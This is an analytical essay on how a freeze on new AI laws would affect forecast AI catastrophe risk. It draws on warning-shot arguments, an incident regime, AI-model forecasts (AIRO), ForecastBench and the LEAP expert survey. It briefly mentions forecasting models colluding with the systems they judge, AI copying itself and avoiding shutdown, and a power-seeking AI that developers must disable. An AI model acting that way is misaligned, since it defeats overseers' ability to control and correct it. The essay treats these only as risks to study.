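Elmore's argument suggests that the response to a warning shot depends heavily on work done beforehand. Advocates sometimes say that regulation is written in blood, and Elmore replies that it is never written in blood alone. Someone has to have explained the danger and proposed a remedy before the disaster, or the public will not connect the two. Commenters on Elmore's essay linked this to political science research on "focusing events", which briefly draw attention to a problem. One recommended keeping policy proposals ready, because officials who suddenly need to act tend to choose whatever plan is available and looks easy.

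Preparation matters more because ordinary lawmaking is slow. According to one reply to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, activists consider six to ten years normal for passing significant legislation. At that pace, a warning in the mid-2040s would come too late to do much good by 2050. A shock can speed up lawmaking, but mostly for proposals that already exist. Advocates can therefore raise r1 to some extent by preparing proposals in advance. Under a freeze, they could still draft laws and build support for them, but no government could adopt them.

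Two people who replied to So8res estimated the chances that a warning shot would come and that the response would be adequate. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 75% chance of a warning shot, a 50% chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would avert a disaster that would otherwise have happened. Multiplied together, these come to 0.66%. Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of a warning shot below 10%, the chance of a serious shift towards safety after one at 80%, and the chance that the shift would be enough at 70%, for a combined chance below 5.6%.

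If these totals are used as e × q, the share of the risk that future rules would remove, a freeze would raise a 6% forecast to 6.04% on Lifland's figures and to at most 6.4% on Larsen's. Both sets of figures were quick guesses in 2022 about whether humanity would survive advanced AI, so they fit the 10% threshold only loosely. Their probabilities of a warning shot also differ more than sevenfold, perhaps partly because Lifland was willing to count as warning shots incidents that hardly resembled the main danger.

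Larsen's figures probably overstate the harm a freeze would do, because most of the hoped-for benefit of a warning shot came from AI researchers changing their priorities. Larsen largely agreed with Soares about governments. The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah also said they valued warning shots mainly for their effect on AI companies and safety research, and a freeze leaves both free to change. Someone who shares this view can believe that warning shots will be very useful and still think that a freeze would do little harm. But the view requires companies to restrain themselves for long enough, and Abaluck doubts that they will, because others would bear part of the harm they risk causing.

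Governments might also act without any disaster. Concern about AI could keep spreading through argument and smaller incidents, or job losses could turn voters against the technology. Politicians also have a personal stake because an AI catastrophe, unlike most industrial accidents, could kill them along with everyone else. They may come to treat AI as they treat a hostile power. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. The usual reply is that most people's beliefs follow vivid experience, which forecasts of unprecedented harm rarely provide.

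If concern alone can produce rules, warning shots matter less but a freeze matters more. Suppose that in the "modest response" case r0 rises from 10% to 30%, to equal r1. A warning shot then makes no difference, but the frozen risk rises from 6.8% to 7.1%, because the freeze blocks more rules that governments would have adopted anyway.

### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

If only weak systems cause survivable disasters, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the obvious remedies will suit weak systems, and even a strong response can fail to address the danger from stronger ones. They imagine that a bioweapon attack would prompt a rush to build better pandemic defences, and that AI companies would say the model was too dumb to notice a "jailbreak" (a trick for getting round its safeguards) and the solution is a smarter one. Armed police robots might provoke outrage against the police and the robots'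 makers, while the companies developing the underlying AI carried on as before. After a large cyberattack, governments might spend more on AI for defence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a response poorly matched to the disaster could still improve safety. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to stop the development of superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. A broad rule also depends less than a narrow one on correctly predicting the next danger. PauseAI's proposal to halt frontier development by default would apply whether that danger came from misuse or from an AI pursuing its own goals.

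One commenter on Elmore's essay thinks accidents are useful because they give engineers a real failure to study, as air crashes do for investigators, and that rules could follow from what the engineers learn. The commenter thinks it is a mistake to look to accidents for political will. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that studying failures this way would work for current AI. After the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA could trace the probable causes to particular parts of the spacecraft. AI companies cannot diagnose their models in that way, so they retrain a misbehaving model until the problem becomes rare. They might not know how to comply with a law that required them to find and remove the cause of an incident.

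A warning could speed up the race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, fear of disaster alone does not slow the rivals. Suppose that whoever deploys first wins a prize V, the loser gets nothing, and both sides face an expected loss L from disaster, whichever of them causes it. Deploying first is worth V − L and coming second is worth −L, so the advantage of going first is V, however large L is. An incident that only raises L therefore leaves the race unchanged, but one that also shows how powerful AI has become may raise both sides' estimates of V.

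This result depends on each side believing that its rival will deploy anyway. The paper contrasts its model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which rivals decide before the race begins whether to develop AI safely. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. So a warning may help before the race begins but do little afterwards. Once the race is under way, liability would remove the incentive to race recklessly only if it matched both sides' combined losses. The paper's other remedy is for the rivals to share the prize, which they might agree to do by contract during a freeze, whereas liability on that scale would probably need new law.

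### Acting before any harm

Some proposals would not wait for a disaster before acting. Abaluck would have regulators act on forecasts. A set of AI models would get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. Each would separately estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer's plans went ahead. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause in frontier development. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

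Abaluck does not set an exact threshold, but says that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. The scheme depends on forecasts that nobody has yet shown to be accurate enough. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best AI models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. The models would first have to forecast more frequent events well, such as release dates and minor security failures. Developers might hide information from the models, and the models might collude with the systems they were judging. To reduce these risks, Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for concealment and a mix of models from different sources.

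An incident regime would rely on events much smaller than a disaster. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that before releasing a frontier model, developers write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours, and a government agency could then help contain the problem, investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega bases the design on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

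This definition does not require confirmed harm, a requirement that Gomez and colleagues criticise. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, and the Hugging Face attack involved one that OpenAI had not released. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. For China, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests building on existing regulations and drafts, and regularly testing developers' models to monitor catastrophic risk.

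A freeze starting in December 2026 would prevent any of these schemes from becoming compulsory. Developers could still voluntarily pilot the forecasting system or write national security cases, and reporting duties already in law would continue. But no legislature could fix weaknesses in those duties, and no agency could gain the power to halt development when a forecast crossed a threshold.

If such a law were already in force when the freeze began, a forecast could trigger a pause, or an agency could order new safeguards after an incident, without anyone passing another rule. Restrictions on developers would tighten and loosen with the evidence while the law stayed the same. A freeze that began after governments had adopted such laws could therefore do much less harm than one of the same length that began now.

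## Forecasts by AI models

The 6% forecast comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. AI models make all of its forecasts and update them every week. Researchers can ask the same model for the risk with and without a policy freeze, which is hard to do at scale with human experts. How informative the difference would be depends on how well AI models forecast, especially when the forecasts are conditional.

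### How AIRO works

AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability that combines results from many tests. The Forecasting Research Institute allows only one model per family. At launch the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Because two companies trained all four, the models may well overlook some of the same things.

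Each model does its own research. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains, the model chooses web searches, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the sources that mattered most. AIRO then takes the unweighted median of the four answers, which for four numbers is the average of the middle two. The forecasts of September 10, 2026 were:

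| Period | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

More than 90% of the risk by 2050 comes after 2030, so governments would have at least four years to change their policies before most of the danger arrived. Annual risk is also highest during the period a freeze would cover. It averages nearly 0.3 percentage points from 2031 to 2050, and less than half that over the following fifty years.

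For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is the outlier, though its forecast is the closest to the 2% that human experts gave in the LEAP survey. The ensemble changes as new models overtake old ones on the ECI. If a model with a higher forecast replaced Opus 5, the median could rise even if nothing in the world had changed.

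AIRO also covers smaller incidents, which could help in estimating the chance of a warning shot. An incident can reach each threshold through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which values a death at $2.2 million, so $100 billion in damage would count as about 45,000 deaths. LEAP's definition of a major harm event requires either $100 billion in damage or only 50 deaths. An AIRO forecast therefore can't simply replace LEAP's 62% in the formula that includes warning shots.

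### Forecasts that depend on capabilities or policy

AIRO's models also make conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest ECI score that any AI will have in six months, then estimates the risk if the score turns out higher or lower than its median prediction. In September the ensemble's median prediction for March 10, 2027 was 176. When the models assumed a score at their own 75th percentile, which they gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

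This is a large response to six months of somewhat faster progress than expected. It may be partly causal, because more capable AI could do more damage, and partly evidential, because a high score in March would suggest that progress will stay fast for years.

The evidential part could cause trouble for a question about a policy freeze, because a model may take the freeze itself as a sign of slow progress. In the "modest response" case, losing future rules raises the risk by only about an eighth. If forecasts move by two-fifths on a modest surprise about capabilities, what a model infers about the pace of progress could easily outweigh the effect of the lost rules. (The factor of 1.42 applies to risk by 2030, and the factor for 2050 could be different.)

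The white paper published with AIRO also presents preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

One reason to take AI forecasts seriously is their performance on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems with superforecasters. A program generates the benchmark's "dataset" questions from records such as stock prices and conflict statistics, while its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

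Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them to the present. The superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although earlier research found that teams do better. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are much like dataset questions. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. When researchers showed these prices to an older model, GPT-4.5, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

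A more recent contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. That margin is far too small to be statistically significant, and it was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best bots therefore seem to be nearly as good as professional forecasters on short-run questions, although individual humans still took the top four places.

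AIRO uses general-purpose models rather than the leading forecasting systems, which companies build around elaborate procedures for finding evidence and combining answers. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind these systems. AIRO chooses its models for their general ability rather than their forecasting record.

The larger gap is between short-run questions and questions about 2050. A system can join the main ForecastBench leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts, but AIRO's 2050 forecast can't be scored for another 24 years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined a 2022 contest among 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, but their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI had differed roughly tenfold.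 Their short-run scores therefore gave no reason to prefer either estimate. Similarly, good short-run scores for an AI model would not show that its 6% forecast is right.

In long-run forecasts, models could also copy published estimates of AI risk instead of market prices. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question specified no time frame, and the models could not search the web. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% when AI researchers answered the same question. The models referred to experts, surveys or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

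Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain by copying. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. Asking a model to reason for longer barely changed its best estimate but raised the upper end of its range. Kauk does not rule out that newer models have some real knowledge of what they can do, but points out that they may simply share more training data.

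AIRO's models can search the web, so they may rely even more on what others have published. Few people have published a numerical forecast that assumes a freeze, so a model would have to work out the effect itself or repeat someone's argument about it. Its freeze forecast could therefore be more independent than its unconditional one, but also less reliable.

### Conditional and causal questions

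When Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced the benchmark, AI models did significantly worse on questions that combined two events. A conditional forecast requires the same skill, because the probability of a catastrophe given a freeze equals the probability of both divided by the probability of a freeze:

P(C|F) = P(C and F) ÷ P(F)

Dividing by the probability of a freeze magnifies errors when a freeze is very unlikely. Suppose a model assigns a 0.1% chance to a freeze and a 0.006% chance to both a freeze and a catastrophe. Its forecast of a catastrophe given a freeze is then 6%. No forecaster can distinguish 0.006% from 0.009%, but using 0.009% would raise that forecast to 9%.

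A later test by the Forecasting Research Institute, in about late 2025, also found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who spoke to experts at the institute, writes that the models did not seem to fully understand the concept. The experts expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. In November 2026 they would not guess whether models had become better than an average smart person at conditional questions, but they thought models were still worse than top superforecasters. They hoped to have a better measurement within a few months.

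The institute tests causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv and already has some results. AI players compete with one another until researchers stop the game at a chosen turn and give a model a written report on the state of the game world. The model then forecasts what will happen, for example whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than they had at turn 60.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes pilot experiments in which researchers reloaded a game, turned a country into a republic or gave it 500 gold, and tested whether telling a model about the change made its forecasts more accurate. Telling Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than any of AIRO's four, about the republic made its forecasts much worse. Its accuracy stayed about the same when it was given a dummy condition that changed nothing, so it could handle a conditional question but apparently misjudged what the change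 would do. This was one pilot with one model, but the same failure would be serious in forecasts about a policy freeze, because a model could understand the question and still give a worse answer than if it had ignored the freeze.

A November 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim* plays each game forward 1,000 times and tests 24 models on conditions that arise naturally during play. It therefore tests how well models forecast after observing an event, while the pilots tested how well they forecast when somebody imposes one. Forecasting the effects of an imposed event matters more for a policy freeze, and a model could be bad at this even if it forecasts well from observed events.

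Another result from the game raises doubt about AIRO's choice of the four models with the highest ECI scores. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts when growth was accelerating but there was a small chance of a sudden change of regime. AI development may be such a situation, because capabilities are growing quickly and either an AI catastrophe or a sudden burst of regulation would break the trend. If the finding carries over, choosing models this way could make AIRO less accurate on the questions that matter most here.

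Performance in Freeciv may not carry over to the real world. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark that uses the game, cautions that good performance on it does not validate policy recommendations for human societies. Countries in the game have no courts or voters, and there are no newspaper articles about their policies for a model to learn from.

Models have had more success with real policies. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), a researcher gave models the plans economists had registered before running their experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The forecasts were good on average, and the models' ranges of uncertainty were fairly accurate and tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict. These are causal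 forecasts about real people. However, a model forecasting the effect of a cash grant, for example, can draw on many earlier experiments with similar grants, whereas no one has run an experiment that resembles a worldwide freeze on AI law.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI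 companies slightly overestimated it.

If AIRO's models make the same mistake, their 6% is probably too low, since their forecasts rise when they assume faster progress. But faster progress could also speed up research on making AI safe.

Correcting the models' view of AI progress could raise the unconditional forecast, but it could either increase or decrease the effect of a freeze. Faster progress would make the rules of December 2026 obsolete sooner, which would make a freeze more harmful. It would also leave governments less time to respond to a warning shot, so a freeze would block fewer rules that could have arrived in time.

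### Comparing two forecasts from the same model

Suppose a model gives a 6% chance of catastrophe in general and a 9% chance under an imposed freeze. By the formula with warning shots, the 6% forecast assumes that future policy would remove a third of the risk. Readers who expect governments to do less can therefore adjust it upward. But the difference between the two forecasts measures the model's assumptions about policy. It is evidence about the actual effect of policy only to the extent that the model is good at causal forecasts of this kind, and so far nobody has shown that any model is.

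The ratio between the two forecasts may be more trustworthy than either number alone. A model that exaggerates all AI risk threefold might give 6% and 6.8% when the correct figures are 2% and about 2.3%, but the proportional increase would still be right. Using the ratio does not correct for a model being wrong about the type of danger. In Kauk's study, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of disaster, and hardly any named malicious use. If misuse is the greater danger, early incidents are more likely than the models' answers imply, and a freeze could do more harm than their ratio suggests.

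Random variation makes small differences between forecasts hard to detect. Kauk asked each model each question five times, and a little under half of the variation in single answers came from differences between runs of the same model at the same setting. The published figures imply that a model's answer typically varied by about four percentage points from run to run. If AIRO's models varied that much, researchers would need nearly 200 runs of each question to distinguish 6% from 6.8% with any confidence. AIRO's models probably vary less, because Kauk's sample includes many weak models, but they may find different sources each time they search. Asking for both forecasts in one conversation would reduce the noise, but it would also hint that the two answers should differ.

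The median can also hide an effect. For example, the four models might give unconditional forecasts of 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, for a median of 6%. If a freeze raised the lowest and highest forecasts by three points each, to 4.5% and 10.5%, and left the other two unchanged, the median would still be 6%, although one forecast would have tripled and another would have risen by two-fifths. AIRO's capability factor avoids this problem by comparing each model's forecast with its own earlier one. A comparison for a freeze should likewise set each model's forecast under a freeze against its own unconditional forecast.

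Researchers could also check whether a model's answers are consistent. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes from experience with an AI forecasting company that AI systems still sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident. For an observed freeze, the unconditional forecast must lie between the forecasts with and without a freeze. For an imposed freeze, researchers could separately ask for the chance of a warning shot, the chance that governments respond with strong rules, and the share of the risk those rules would remove. If a model forecasts a 6% risk without an imposed freeze and 9% with one, but its separate estimates imply that future rules would remove only a tenth of the risk, its answers are inconsistent. The separate estimates would support a frozen risk of about 6.7%.

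## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Human experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, a third of the AI models' 6%. The experts' figure is the median answer in Wave 9 of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. LEAP's experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. When the survey began in 2025, the panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute reweights the public's answers to represent the US population. The same people return month after month and explain their answers in writing, which may help researchers tell real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters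 expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

For a catastrophe, the institute asked about an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked panelists to assume particular rates of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

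| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

On a similar question in the institute's 2022 tournament, subject experts gave a 5% chance by 2050 and superforecasters gave 0.73%. LEAP's 2% falls between the two, but it comes from different people, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

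In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Both groups therefore assume some adaptation, and a freeze would prevent part of it. If lost time for lawmaking explained the whole fivefold gap between the slow-progress and rapid-progress forecasts, a freeze would push the slow-progress forecast from 1% towards 5%. But much of the gap must have other causes, because AI that outperforms the best humans could do more damage under any set of laws, and companies and the public also need time to adapt, which they would still have under a freeze.

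In the illustrative cases used earlier, a freeze would raise the risk from 2% to about 2.3% if it prevented a modest government response to a warning shot, and to 3.5% if it prevented a strong one. An expert who instead took 24 years without new AI laws as a sign of slow progress might lower their forecast from 2% towards 1%.

### Harm events and government action

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. An event in 2035 would leave fifteen years to regulate in response before 2050, which is enough to pass a major law even if it takes the six to ten years that activists consider normal. Perhaps half of the events that experts expect would leave less than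 fifteen years.

Some of the events panelists expect may not lead to broad new rules. Panelists most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. A power failure could be hard to trace to AI, and a military accident might lead only to rules for armies. The chance of a warning shot that turns governments against dangerous AI development could therefore be well below 62%. It could also be higher, because a warning shot need not kill anyone.

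The institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The US order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models did not count because the models were already public. Those who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that AI was already dangerous enough. They also pointed to the powers the EU gained in August 2026 under Article 93 of its AI Act. Those who expected a late restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

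The 50% is weaker evidence than it first seems against the view that governments will do next to nothing, because restricting one release is a much smaller step than passing a law that covers every developer. A restriction also might not need a new law. The EU already has this power under Article 93, and could still use it on the loose reading of a freeze. Forecasts of new rules were lower, at least in 2025. In October of that year, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the US would require safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029, whether by law, regulation or executive order. They gave a 10% chance that the US government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. Both forecasts predate the incidents of 2026, and both deadlines fall more than twenty years before 2050.

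The late-restriction argument also implies that if company restraint replaces state action, a freeze does little harm for as long as the restraint lasts. Someone who expects few new laws because companies restrain themselves can keep a low forecast of catastrophe under a freeze. Other panelists' forecasts are low partly because they expected warning events to bring protective mandates before deaths reached 10% of humanity, so they should raise those forecasts under a freeze.

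### Why the medians cannot be combined

The 62% chance of a harm event should not be multiplied by the 50% chance of a restriction to get a 31% chance that an incident leads to regulation. Even if both questions were about exactly the right things, the median forecaster on one may be a different person from the median forecaster on the other.

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a warning shot at 90%, 60% and 10%, and the chance of strong rules after one at 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. But the forecasters' individual estimates of both happening are 9%, 30% and 9%, so the median is only 9%. Multiplying the two medians would therefore greatly overstate how likely the panel thinks reactive regulation is.

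*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The questions cover different periods and conditions. The 50% is the chance of a restriction by 2030 rather than 2050, whether or not a harm event comes first. These figures also can't produce a forecast under a freeze without an estimate of how much risk new rules would remove, which is the e in the formula with warning shots.

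The institute avoided the problem with medians in one comparison. To find AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century, it calculated the share for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. A future wave could do the same for a freeze by comparing each panelist's forecasts with and without one.

### Earlier attempts to explain the disagreement

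Two earlier projects tried to find out why people's estimates of AI risk differ so much, and both touched on how society would respond. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, work with eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the results of this "adversarial collaboration". The funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts, so this group did not represent AI researchers in general.

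Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap.

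The institute found four main long-run disagreements: how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how adequately society would respond. The last is close to the dispute over a freeze, but it can't account for much of the gap by itself. If the groups disagreed only about society's response, and the concerned group expected none, the skeptics would have to think a response would remove 99.4% of the risk. If the skeptics expected it to remove 90%, their forecast without it would rise from 0.12% to only 1.2%, still far below the concerned group's 20%.

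The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views. One of the best questions the project found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. If politicians think like the skeptics, a demonstration that harms nobody could make them slightly more willing to regulate.

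In the second project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked more systematically for informative questions about the risk of AI reducing the human population below 5,000 by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each to name plausible events that would significantly change their forecast. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would rate the risk if it did or did not happen.

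The researchers scored each question by how far its answer would be expected to move a forecaster, as a percentage of the most that any information could move them. An event that would completely change someone's mind scores low if they think it will almost certainly never happen. Among the questions in the final comparison, the highest score went to one about AI causing large-scale deaths before 2050 and meeting an ineffectual response:

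| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take over administrative decisions on a large scale | 3.55% |
| AI developers have to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of over $5 million | 1.59% |
| Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

An example of the second event would be AI systems in one country freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The last question came from a popular forecasting platform, and its score was nearly 50 times lower than the first question's.

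The scores don't show that the response to a disaster matters enormously or that rules on computing power hardly matter. The top question combines mass deaths with a failed response, and the deaths alone would probably alarm a skeptic. To isolate the effect of the response, the researchers would have had to ask for the risk after the same disaster with a good response and with a bad one. The question about computing power may have scored low because governments are more likely to restrict computing power if AI looks dangerous. A restriction could therefore be evidence of greater danger as well as a protection against it, and the two effects could cancel out in the forecast.

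Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on the same outcome, comes closer to the right comparison. Its traders put the chance at 66% if there is an AI catastrophe before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and at 4% if the response is sufficient. This sixteenfold gap is weaker evidence that a freeze would be dangerous than it looks, because a response is most likely to be insufficient when the AI is already too powerful to stop, and new laws would not help much then. The market also had few traders, and they bet only play money.

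McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. Eight forecasters made quick judgments about very unlikely events many decades away. The participants were all either highly concerned experts or fairly skeptical superforecasters, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of starting out worried.

### How far to trust the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such forecasts at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways, none of which works for human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed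 thousands of small impacts and know how frequency varies with size, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Track records are also little help in judging forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, but they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a common scoring rule. They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it and because some scoring rules penalize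 forecasters far more for dismissing a rare event that happens than for exaggerating the risk of one that doesn't.

The figure of a hundred million assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions they get outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions about events with less than a 1% chance, a little over a thousand questions would be enough. That could show who overestimates the chance of rare events in general, but not who is right about AI catastrophe, because nobody could assemble a thousand similar cases.

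Large-scale evidence about forecasting is more favourable but has the same limit. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The predicted probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts covered periods of hours to years, not decades. Abaluck would avoid very long horizons by basing regulation on forecasts of at most twelve months, but those would still concern rare disasters.

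The objection is strongest against the 2% itself. It is weaker against an estimate of how much a freeze would change that number, because some parts of the estimate have precedents. For instance, governments have responded to many disasters in other industries, and those cases can help estimate the chance that they would respond to one caused by AI. No similar precedents exist for how much of the risk the resulting rules would remove. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a state needs reasons its citizens can accept before it limits their freedom, and that a probability alone is not such a reason. That seems right, but it applies equally to a low probability used to defend inaction and a high one used to defend restrictions.

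A simpler problem is that respondents may misread a question. LEAP's white paper originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal showed, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, that the survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, but expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, should answer that question with 36% rather than 23%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

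The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the survey. Its researchers replied that they needed a question they could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress has been, and that the error had no large effect on the main findings. The error does not affect the Wave 9 forecasts for slow and rapid progress, because panelists assumed each scenario. But it shows how combining LEAP's figures can mislead. Weighting the 5% for rapid progress by 23% and the 1% for slow progress by 77% gives 1.9%, almost exactly the experts' 2%. The match is a coincidence, because the calculation leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario and treats the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, which it was not. A question about an imposed freeze would be harder to understand than the one panelists misread.

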